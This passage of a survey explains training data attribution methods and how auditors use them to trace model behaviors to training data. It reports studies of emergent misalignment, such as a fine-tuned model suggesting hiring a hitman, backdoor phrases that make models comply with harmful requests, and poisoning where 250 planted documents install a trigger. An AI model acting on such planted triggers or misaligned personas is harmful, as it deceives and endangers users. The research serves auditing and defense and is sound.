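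Leaving out H can change the ranking. Suppose the fee model has a second parameter for monthly plans, which it learns from 100 dialogues. In 25 of them the employee names a fee of $20, so this parameter also ends at 5. We measure the sum of the two parameters. A $20 dialogue has a gradient of −15 for either plan, so the dot product gives both kinds the same score. The influence function gives 3.75 for the annual dialogue and 0.15 for a monthly one. Removing the annual dialogue and retraining lowers the sum by 5, while removing a monthly one lowers it by about 0.15. The dot product doesn't account for the 99 other dialogues that also determine the monthly parameter.

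Other methods keep an approximation of H. Even for the network of about two million parameters that Kreer and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the full matrix would have 3.9 trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates each layer's curvature separately, as a product of two much smaller matrices. It covers only linear and convolutional layers. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network by a linear model around its trained parameters. It compresses the gradients by projecting them onto random directions, which roughly preserves their dot products, and then corrects for curvature in this smaller space. By averaging over a handful of trained models, it can match methods that need thousands.

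Researchers have scaled related methods up to pre-training. Kreer and colleagues describe one, TrackStar, which has been used on a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens. It stores a compressed gradient for every training example, which can take up to 87 terabytes.

### Conditions that deep networks break

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Developers usually stop training a deep network before it reaches a minimum, so the gradients don't add up to zero. H often has no inverse, because many changes to the parameters leave the training loss the same.

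For example, the training data for the refund model in the previous section fix the sum of its two weights at 1 but leave their difference free. H is zero in the direction that changes only the difference, so it has no inverse. But the difference determines whether the model refunds a customer who has a receipt for an old purchase.

The usual fix, damping, adds a small number γ to every diagonal entry of H, which is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the trained parameters. The formula then has a solution, but it estimates how the existing model would adjust if it had to stay near its current parameters, whereas a model retrained from scratch could end up far from them.

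Kreer and colleagues' Bayesian influence function avoids the inverse. It starts at the trained parameters and takes many small, noisy training steps, with a pull back toward the starting point. At each step, it records the loss on the training example and the measurement being studied. The score is the negative covariance of the two. If the measurement is the loss on a test example, and both losses tend to rise and fall together, the training example probably helps with the test example. For the four annual dialogues, this method with no pull gives exactly 3.75, the same as the classical formula. For deep networks, it can also capture more complicated shapes of the loss than a single curvature matrix can. The result depends on the amount of noise and the strength of the pull, and the researchers say nobody yet has a rigorous understanding of how to choose them.

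### Groups of examples

An auditor usually cares about the effect of a group of training examples, rather than one example in 100,000. The natural estimate is the sum of the members' scores, but it can be wrong. In the worked example, removing all three dialogues without a fee raises θ by 15, while their scores add up to only 3.75.

Redundancy can make the error much worse. Suppose again that the chatbot learns to invent fees whenever its training data contain at least 20 of the 50 fee dialogues. Removing any one of them leaves 49, so each has an individual effect of zero. Even perfectly accurate individual scores would therefore add up to zero, although removing all 50 dialogues eliminates the habit.

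*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes a case where the choice of unit, documents or tokens, mattered. Coalson and colleagues pre-trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents behind its toxic outputs. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them cut it by 33% but also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens. A refined method that suppressed the influence of about 2% of the tokens cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

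In the same experiment, tokens chosen with the 160-million-parameter model also worked for models with up to a billion parameters. This is some evidence that a small model can be used in place of a larger one, which would save a great deal of computation. But all the models trained on the same collection of text, and a billion parameters is still small. A small model also can't be used to attribute a behavior that appears only in large models.

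### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually test attribution against retraining with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a model on each and record the actual measurement, such as the loss on a test example.
3. Predict the same measurement by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Rank the subsets by actual and by predicted measurement, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

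A score of 1 means the method orders the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Because only the order matters, the influence function would get a perfect score on the four removals in the worked example, even though it predicts 8.75 where retraining gives 20.

The best results come from *MAGIC*, which computes the influence function exactly instead of approximating H. It works backward through the entire training run to calculate how each example's weight at each step affected the final measurement. The table compares it with TRAK and EK-FAC when a random 1% of the training data is removed.

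| Training task | MAGIC | TRAK and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Image network on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | at most about 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model | 0.97 | no better than chance |

MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude, and the researchers had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph. Part of the gap may come from the test, which fixes the seed, while methods such as TRAK aim to predict an average over seeds. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because the influence function is exact only for tiny changes.

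Each MAGIC measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so tracing 1,000 answers would take the equivalent of several thousand training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC take more compute for a single answer but hardly any more for each additional one. MAGIC also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which standard training often doesn't. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

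Kreer and colleagues compared their Bayesian influence function with EK-FAC, TRAK and plain gradient similarity on CIFAR-10, with 100 retraining runs per setting. It did about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than TRAK and gradient similarity, although TRAK might have improved with more checkpoints. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, the Bayesian influence function did worse than EK-FAC. In a separate speed test, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models, because EK-FAC needs a lot of computation to prepare its approximation of H.

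When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with five seeds, the LDS changed substantially from seed to seed, with the scores for the Bayesian method, EK-FAC and gradient similarity mostly rising and falling together. They conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples. Their scores are also hard to compare with MAGIC's, because their formula correlates predictions across test images within one retraining run, while MAGIC's correlates them across retraining runs for one test example. A method could score well on their formula partly by identifying which images are difficult in general.

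An auditor can learn little about targeted removals even from a high LDS. A random 1% of the shop's data would contain, on average, half of one fee dialogue. A method could therefore predict the effects of such random removals very well without ever being tested on removing all 50 fee dialogues.

### Influence functions on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* In one experiment, they fine-tuned each model on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. This raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 complied with from 0.24% to about 90%. For each harmful answer, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was one of the 20.

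They tried two approximations of the influence function, DataInf and LiSSA, as well as plain gradient similarity. They compared these with RepSim, which doesn't use gradients and instead measures how similar the model's internal activations are for two texts. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 2.

| Method | Half of the data harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
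| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

A random choice would be right 8% of the time in the last column, so none of the gradient methods beat chance there. The example RepSim ranked first was almost always harmful, but RepSim was much worse at finding all the harmful examples, which matters more to an auditor who wants to clean the dataset. With 8% harmful data, its top 20 included about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and a sixth for Mistral.

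The pattern was similar with backdoors, hidden phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests. When the training data contained one such phrase, the gradient methods found an example with the right phrase in 72% to 73% of cases for Llama 2. With five different phrases, their accuracy fell to between 26% and 43%, while RepSim stayed at 100%.

Li and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that damping overwhelms the curvature, so the damped inverse of H is nearly the same in every direction and the influence function turns into gradient similarity. This fits the similar results of LiSSA and gradient similarity, but the mathematical argument Li and colleagues give is too general. In a direction with curvature h and damping λ, the damped inverse is 1/(h + λ), which is close to 1/λ only if h is much smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1 and h = 10, the two differ by a factor of about 100.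 Even if most directions are flat, the gradients may lie mainly in the others, where the approximation can fail.

Another proposed cause is that fine-tuning doesn't settle at a clear minimum, and the accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint. The third is that the distance the parameters move is a poor indicator of how behavior changes. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama 2's parameters by about 0.13, but compliance with harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points in one case and 90.71 in the other. This rules out distance as a measure of influence on behavior. It is weaker evidence against the full formula, because the factor ∇φ accounts for the direction of movement.

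### Benchmarks with look-alike documents

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around practical uses of attribution. One task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, the harmless data also include look-alikes, such as polite refusals of unsafe requests. The table shows average precision for Llama 3.2 1B, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores below 0.01. LESS is a gradient similarity method that adjusts for how the training program updates the parameters, and WildGuard is a safety classifier that doesn't use attribution.

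| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| RepSim | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods often confused refusals with the kind of answer being refused. RepSim did too, and its score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.989 to 0.585. Its near-perfect results in the experiment by Li and colleagues may therefore be due in large part to how easy it was to tell harmful requests from the other training data.

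In the benchmark's data-selection test, attribution had little advantage for the computation it required. After pre-training to 30,000 steps, models averaged 49.8% with random data, 50.3% with data selected by gradient similarity, and 50.6% with data selected by a simple classifier of educational value. Gradient similarity took about ten times as much computation as the classifier. No method was best at every task.

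Topic matching is an even bigger problem when the text of an answer barely resembles its source. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events, and trained nine language models on them. They asked the models questions and tried to trace each answer to the article it came from. For each article, they created "anti-documents" that kept the topic and much of the wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answer.

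They compared eleven baselines that search by words or meaning with their own scorer, trained on answers with known sources. The table shows how often the correct source was among the first ten results, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best baseline | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
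| Many words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The drop for indirect questions suggests that the baselines depended heavily on overlap between question, answer and article. Training on known sources helped, but an auditor of an ordinary model would rarely have such data, and even the trained scorer missed most sources of answers to indirect questions. The experiment didn't test influence functions, so it doesn't show whether gradients would do better. The researchers also warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, not proof that it caused the answer.

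### Disagreement between methods

Methods that estimate the same effect reasonably well should produce similar rankings. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) checked this in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* for 12 methods in four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents in each case.

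The rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. The researchers also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and text embeddings. These patterns were similar across models.

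The prediction test may overstate agreement because it fits a separate predictor for each query, and that predictor can reverse a ranking. Schoenegger and Roth found good predictability between influence functions and gradient similarity but a negligible rank correlation. If the two methods had ordered 75% of document pairs the same way, their rank correlation, as measured by Kendall's τ, would be about 0.5. The most likely explanation is that the two rankings ran in opposite directions for some queries. For those queries, the top documents of one method would be near the bottom of the other's list.

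Because the methods disagree, an auditor can't substitute a low-compute text search for gradients, or choose a method after seeing which one gives the most convenient answer. The study didn't compare any of the methods with retraining, so the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

### The case for attribution

Several of these tests arguably don't measure what influence functions estimate. Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential ones and didn't check by removing them one at a time. If 19 harmful examples do almost as much damage as 20, removing any one of them has little effect, and a low score for each would be correct. They also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, and RepSim's selections worked better on two of three tasks. But that tests whether a subset is sufficient to teach a skill, while influence functions estimate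 the effect of a small change to the full dataset. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why harmless examples about recycling paper or linear regression should rank highest for a question about insider trading.

The results of *MAGIC* support another reply, that the approximations cause the poor predictions and the underlying idea is sound. Exact influence functions predicted the effects of random removals almost perfectly, including for a language model with two billion parameters. This is strong evidence against the view that language models are too complicated for a linear prediction to work. The evidence covers only fine-tuning, small random removals and loss on test questions, and the same computation is not feasible for the pre-training of a large model.

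Gradient methods also did better than text matching in one part of *DATE-LM*. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training documents, for example Microsoft with Google, so that a search for the original name would miss the relevant documents. The table shows the share of relevant documents among the 50 top-ranked documents.

| Model | Word search | RepSim | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
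| Pythia 1B | 30.5% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.6% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% |

Gradients clearly outperform word search in all three models. Their advantage over RepSim is large only for Pythia and disappears for the 8-billion-parameter model. Retraining experiments in the same paper support the methods more strongly. Removing the documents they found changed the models' factual answers, and removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made a retrained model safer.

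### From a score to a claim

A high score is a hypothesis that an auditor can test by retraining. Suppose training on all of the shop's dialogues produces a chatbot that invents fees in 40% of runs. The auditor removes the 50 dialogues with the highest scores and trains ten new chatbots, none of which invents fees. If the removal had made no difference, the probability of this result would be only about 0.6%. The auditor should also retrain without 50 random dialogues, to check that the difference depends on which dialogues are removed.

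The scores may have been right even if the habit survives the removal, because the remaining fee dialogues may be enough to teach it. If the habit disappears, the auditor has evidence that the removed dialogues were necessary but still doesn't know why. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* points out that a successful change to the data does not confirm the explanation that motivated it. The 50 dialogues might have taught the fee through their explicit statements or through some other feature they share.

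A list of low scores doesn't support an absence claim. Every score is computed for a measurement that someone chose, so looking for the causes of invented fees won't reveal a habit that nobody thought to measure. Even with the right measurement, every score can be zero although the model has the disposition. The refund model fits its training data perfectly, so the gradient of every training example is zero. With damping, every dialogue then has zero influence on how the model handles an old purchase with a receipt. These scores are correct, because removing any one dialogue would not change the policy, which depends on the seed.

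Scores can also be low because a cause is spread across many examples, as with the 52% tilt toward the more expensive plan. Removing one dialogue that recommends that plan lowers its share by only about 0.0005 percentage points, so no score would stand out.

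## Behaviors traced to a small part of the data

An attribution score predicts the result of retraining. The prediction is easiest to check when researchers already know which data is harmful, usually because they added it themselves. They can then test whether the scores identify the harmful examples and whether retraining without those examples removes the behavior.

### Narrow training data, broad misbehavior

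Many of these experiments study an effect that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained a security vulnerability without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, when a user complained about their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

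Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for educational purposes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the result to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, each with a correct answer and two kinds of wrong answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not.

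The order of the data matters too. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on harmless examples. About 200 of these examples suppressed the misalignment completely. An auditor who finds thousands of harmful examples in a training set therefore hasn't shown that the finished model is misaligned, because later data may have suppressed their effect.

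The share of bad data also matters when good and bad answers address the same kind of question. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when just 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect, and that the harm rose rapidly with that share. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that rewriting coding data as requests for advice, or the reverse, significantly lowered the misalignment rate although the content stayed the same. A summary of a dataset by topic would therefore leave out its format, which can affect misalignment.

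Small differences in these rates call for caution. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether they counted a score exactly at the threshold as misaligned. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were still graded as misaligned. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence that the training data taught the model anything malicious.

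### Removing the most influential bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether some bad advice does more damage than the rest. They used three of Wang and colleagues' datasets, which contain wrong advice on careers, education and cars, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples from one dataset at a time. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 9, with scores below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the answers were graded as aligned. After fine-tuning on the career advice, about 45% were misaligned.

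Paulo and colleagues scored the examples with EK-FAC, the approximate influence function from the previous section, and with a version of gradient similarity. They measured the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers to the same question, so that an example wouldn't score highly just for being advice in English. They then removed 20% of the examples and trained again. Each condition had 12 runs, one for each combination of four seeds for the starting weights and three orders of the data. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, the safety classifier.

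| Career advice removed before training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Twelve runs with 440 answers each give 5,280 answers per condition. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points. Answers from the same run aren't fully independent, but chance is still unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 15 points between removing the least and the most influential examples. The same judge graded every condition, so the problem Gupta and colleagues describe affects the comparison less than it affects the rates. Scores computed from half of the 44 questions worked about as well on the full set, which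 suggests that the scores don't merely fit the questions used to compute them.

The rise after removing the least influential examples makes sense because their advice is milder, so removing them makes the remaining examples more extreme on average. In one of them, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced courses, and the answer recommends a free introduction for beginners. An answer in one of the most influential examples tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random.

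### Sufficient without being necessary

Paulo and colleagues also trained models on small subsets of the career advice. A random 5%, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than all 5,900. When they chose the 5% by influence score, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to about 60%. Even 20% is far above the rate before fine-tuning, so examples with low influence can also cause misalignment. A model trained on the least influential 20% of the data learned the narrow task less well, giving bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset.

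These results show that, in a real model, a subset of the data can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary. The random 295 examples are enough to produce the behavior, but the other 5,605 would produce it too. The most influential 1,180 are not necessary either, since the misalignment rate is still about 40% without them. An auditor who deleted either subset would not have solved the problem.

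The cause is spread out within the 5,900 examples, since almost any few hundred of them are enough to produce the misalignment. But it is concentrated relative to all the training data, because the 5,900 examples are a tiny part of the trillions of tokens the model trained on. Replacing all 5,900 with correct advice prevents the misalignment, at least in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. An auditor would have to find the whole group.

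One pass over 1% of the data, or 59 examples, produced little misalignment, but this may be due more to the small amount of training than to the examples. At 16 examples per update, 59 examples give only four updates, compared with 369 for the full dataset, and the standard setup gradually raises the learning rate over the first ten. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, training on the most influential 1% reproduced most of the misalignment, while training on the least influential 1% barely raised it. If an auditor's subset happened to be those least influential 59 examples, retraining on it would make a harmful dataset look nearly harmless.

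To test whether the scores were also informative between the extremes, the researchers sorted the data by influence, split it into ten equal parts and trained on each part separately. The rate was about 20 points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential. It generally fell as influence decreased across the whole range, though not at every step.

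In a further test, half of the training data was good advice. Given one good and one bad example, WildGuard ranked the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the top 20% by EK-FAC lowered misalignment slightly more than removing the top 20% by WildGuard, even though WildGuard's selection contained more bad advice. A classifier's harmfulness score doesn't measure how much a particular model will learn from a text. The least influential 20% of this mixed dataset was almost all good advice, and training on it produced no misalignment.

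### Different models, different culprits

Every model Paulo and colleagues trained on these datasets became misaligned, including ten from the Qwen and Llama families. But the ranking of which examples mattered most varied between models. Rankings from two seeds of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for the career and education advice.

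Retraining confirmed the disagreement. When the researchers filtered Olmo's data with another model's scores, the gap between removing the least and the most influential examples was usually smaller than with Olmo's own scores. Filtering for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Models of the same family didn't reliably produce more similar rankings than models of different families, and when one model's ranking worked well for another, the reverse wasn't necessarily true. These results are less encouraging than those in the previous section, where tokens chosen with a small model also reduced toxicity in larger ones. An auditor without access to the target model's weights could still learn something from an open model, but might miss the examples that most influenced the target.

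It is also unclear what makes an example influential. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice for traits such as wrongness, potential harm and overconfidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did. An auditor can use the influence scores to decide which examples to remove from this dataset, but they don't provide a rule for recognizing dangerous examples in another one.

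### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

Ordinary influence functions start from particular answers, so they may pick up an answer's wording or topic rather than its malice. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trait, such as "evil". It uses a vector v, a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks the trait. The dot product v · a, where a is the activations on a test input, measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence uses v · a as the measurement φ in the influence function and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

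They also derive two shortcuts that avoid gradients. The simpler one, Vector Filter, scores each training example by its value of v · a. Projection Difference subtracts the value for the response the model would have given anyway, so an example scores highly only if it would push the model toward the trait. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, Projection Difference took 142 and Vector Filter took 57.

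Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, which contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or faulty arithmetic mixed with an equal amount of harmless data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had a judge rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the rating in every setting, and Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Vector Filter worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic, where nothing in the text looks evil.

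Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples often made a model much more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an evil rating of roughly 1 after training on the full dataset and around 10 after training on the selected subset. Part of this increase probably occurs because half of the full dataset was harmless, while a good selection is mostly harmful. A random sample of the harmful half would be the right comparison. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, where all the data was bad, training on even a random 5% did slightly more harm than training on all of it. An auditor who retrains a model on suspicious data can therefore produce a much stronger form of a behavior that the target model hardly shows.

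The effects were smaller on real data. Kowal and colleagues trained a model on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. This result is useful to a developer who wants a safer model, but it is weaker as evidence about causes, because the smaller dataset also changed the amount of training, and a difference of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale could depend on the judge.

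A concept vector may also work for one dataset and fail for another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* describes an experiment that extracted a direction for misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a second model, trained from the same base model on bad medical advice, made it more misaligned, while removing the second model's own direction made it less misaligned.

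### Data that resembles the behavior, and data that doesn't

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, show that resemblance can be misleading. They identified internal features that make models misaligned when amplified, and searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. They found stories about villains, domination and manipulation, which look like a plausible origin for a malicious persona.

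But fine-tuning on 1,000 of these documents, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, did not reliably misalign any model. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate rose to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. The same procedure with random documents gave 4.0%, so both the content and its form affected the result. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. The documents could still have shaped the features during pre-training, and testing that would require pre-training a model without them.

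Data that looks harmless poses the opposite problem. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples with those of a misaligned model's harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, which is not much better than chance. The same training data can therefore be much easier to trace in one model than in another.

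Reddy and colleagues then applied the method to all 939,343 examples of Tülu 3 and removed the 20% whose gradients were most like those of unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into harmful answers, and the success rate of an automated attack fell by up to 22%. Many of the removed examples, such as failed calls to software tools and arithmetic word problems, contained nothing that a content filter would flag. This is evidence that the removed examples made models easier to trick, but there were nearly 188,000 of them, too many to count as a small subset that someone could read.

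### A planted behavior in reinforcement learning

So far, the models imitated fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses and the training program reinforces the ones that earn a high reward, so much of the training data comes into existence only during the run. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution can find the responses that taught a model a planted behavior. The test system, BehaviorTrace, trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contains "frobnitz":

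1. The model first trains for 200 steps on ten examples of the pairing, so that it sometimes produces the word.
2. It then goes through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. At each step, it writes four responses to each of four prompts, and training shifts it toward the responses that earn more than the average for their prompt.
3. During the first 200 of these steps, a random half of the responses are eligible for a bonus, which they earn if they contain QZXBT.
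4. At the end, 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz" measure how often the model writes the word.

The responses that earned the bonus are the intended cause. To confirm that they had an effect, Nautiyal removed them and retrained with three seeds. The share of test prompts that elicited the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing an equal number of other, randomly chosen responses changed nothing with any seed. There were only 20 test prompts, so the drops correspond to seven, three and six prompts and their sizes are imprecise, but the contrast with random removal is consistent across seeds.

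This confirmation has two limits. First, Nautiyal ran the removal test in a closely matched earlier setup, where the bonus applied throughout training, and not in the runs used to evaluate attribution. Second, the rewarded responses strengthened the behavior but were not its only cause. With the first seed, the model still wrote the word for about 65% of the prompts after the removal, because the ten warm-up examples had already taught it the pairing.

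Nautiyal then used several attribution methods to rank all the responses. Each method's score was the share of its top g responses that were rewarded, where g is the total number of rewarded responses. A control ranked the responses by gradient size alone, with no information about which behavior to look for.

| Rewarded responses among the top-ranked | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
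| All steps: gradient similarity | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| All steps: gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| *All steps: chance* | *9.4%* | *9.4%* | *8.6%* |
| Early steps only: gradient similarity | 47.3% | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| Early steps only: gradient size alone | 46.6% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| *Early steps only: chance* | *47.2%* | *46.8%* | *43.2%* |

In the first row, gradient similarity scores more than four times chance, but gradient size does about as well. Under this training method, if all four responses to a prompt earn the same reward, none is above average and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. The bonus creates differences in reward, so steps with bonuses tend to have larger gradients. Both rankings therefore identified the steps in which the model was learning something. Among the early steps with a nonzero gradient, no method was more than about three percentage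 points from chance. None could have done much better, because the system recorded a single gradient for all 16 responses in a step.

So Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each of a new set of responses, which the partly trained model wrote after 100 steps. By then, between 82% and 93% of the responses contained QZXBT, and the model gave a low probability to responses without it. As a result, the average probability of a response's tokens, a simple measure of fluency, identified the responses with the word at least as well as any gradient method did on the same responses. An attribution method can appear to detect the cause of a behavior when it only detects which responses are typical of the model.

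After a correction for fluency, the results varied from seed to seed. The table shows how often each measure ranked a response containing the word higher than one without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 48.6% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Size of the gradient | 72.6% | 52.4% | 73.7% |

Only the size was informative with seed 0, and only the direction with seed 1. When the seed 1 model wrote a new set of responses, the figure for direction fell from 62.4% to 52.6%, which is consistent with guessing. A researcher with one seed and one set of responses could have reported either that attribution works or that it fails. The strength of the behavior also varied under identical settings, with the three final models writing the word for 20, 8 and 14 of the 20 test prompts.

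For all three seeds, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone did point in a similar direction to a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses. It did not match a target with the word artificially placed at the start of a reply. The word is a small part of a long response, so averaging over the whole response may hide its signal. An earlier version of the code failed because it recorded only the first 65,536 of the model's parameters. These didn't include the parameters for the trigger words, so any ranking based on them would have been meaningless.

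The experiment used one small model, one planted behavior and one training algorithm. A text search for QZXBT would find nearly all the rewarded responses, so the experiment can't show what attribution would add for a behavior without such an obvious mark. It does show that comparing a method with random ranking isn't enough. An auditor should also compare it with ranking by gradient size and by fluency, and repeat the test with several seeds.

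### Causes too rare for a sample

All of these methods score every training example. An auditor who looks only at a random sample can miss the documents that taught a behavior, because there may be only a few hundred of them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to measure how many planted documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found that 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

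The effect depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. The same 250 documents worked on the largest models, even though those models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In separate fine-tuning experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the effect of a fixed number of planted ones. This seems to conflict with emergent misalignment, where the share of bad data matters. A likely reason for the difference is that correct advice competes directly with incorrect advice on similar questions, whereas clean text never contains the trigger phrase, so training on it does little to weaken the model's response to that phrase.

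If a dataset contains 250 such documents and an auditor samples each document independently with probability q, the sample misses all 250 with probability (1 − q)²⁵⁰.

| Random sample | Planted documents expected | Chance of none | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the data | 0.25 | 78% | 3% |
| 1% of the data | 2.5 | 8% | 71% |
| 10% of the data | 25 | practically zero | practically 100% |

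A 1% sample will therefore usually contain a planted document. But 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training mix is nearly 39 million documents, and the auditor would have to notice two or three strange ones among them.

Retraining on the 1% sample wouldn't reveal the behavior either. Whether a model acquires the behavior depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the data. Random sampling keeps the share roughly the same but reduces the number from 250 to two or three, and even 100 were too few. Fewer than one in 3,000 such samples would contain ten or more. To get even 100 on average, the auditor would have to keep 40% of the data.

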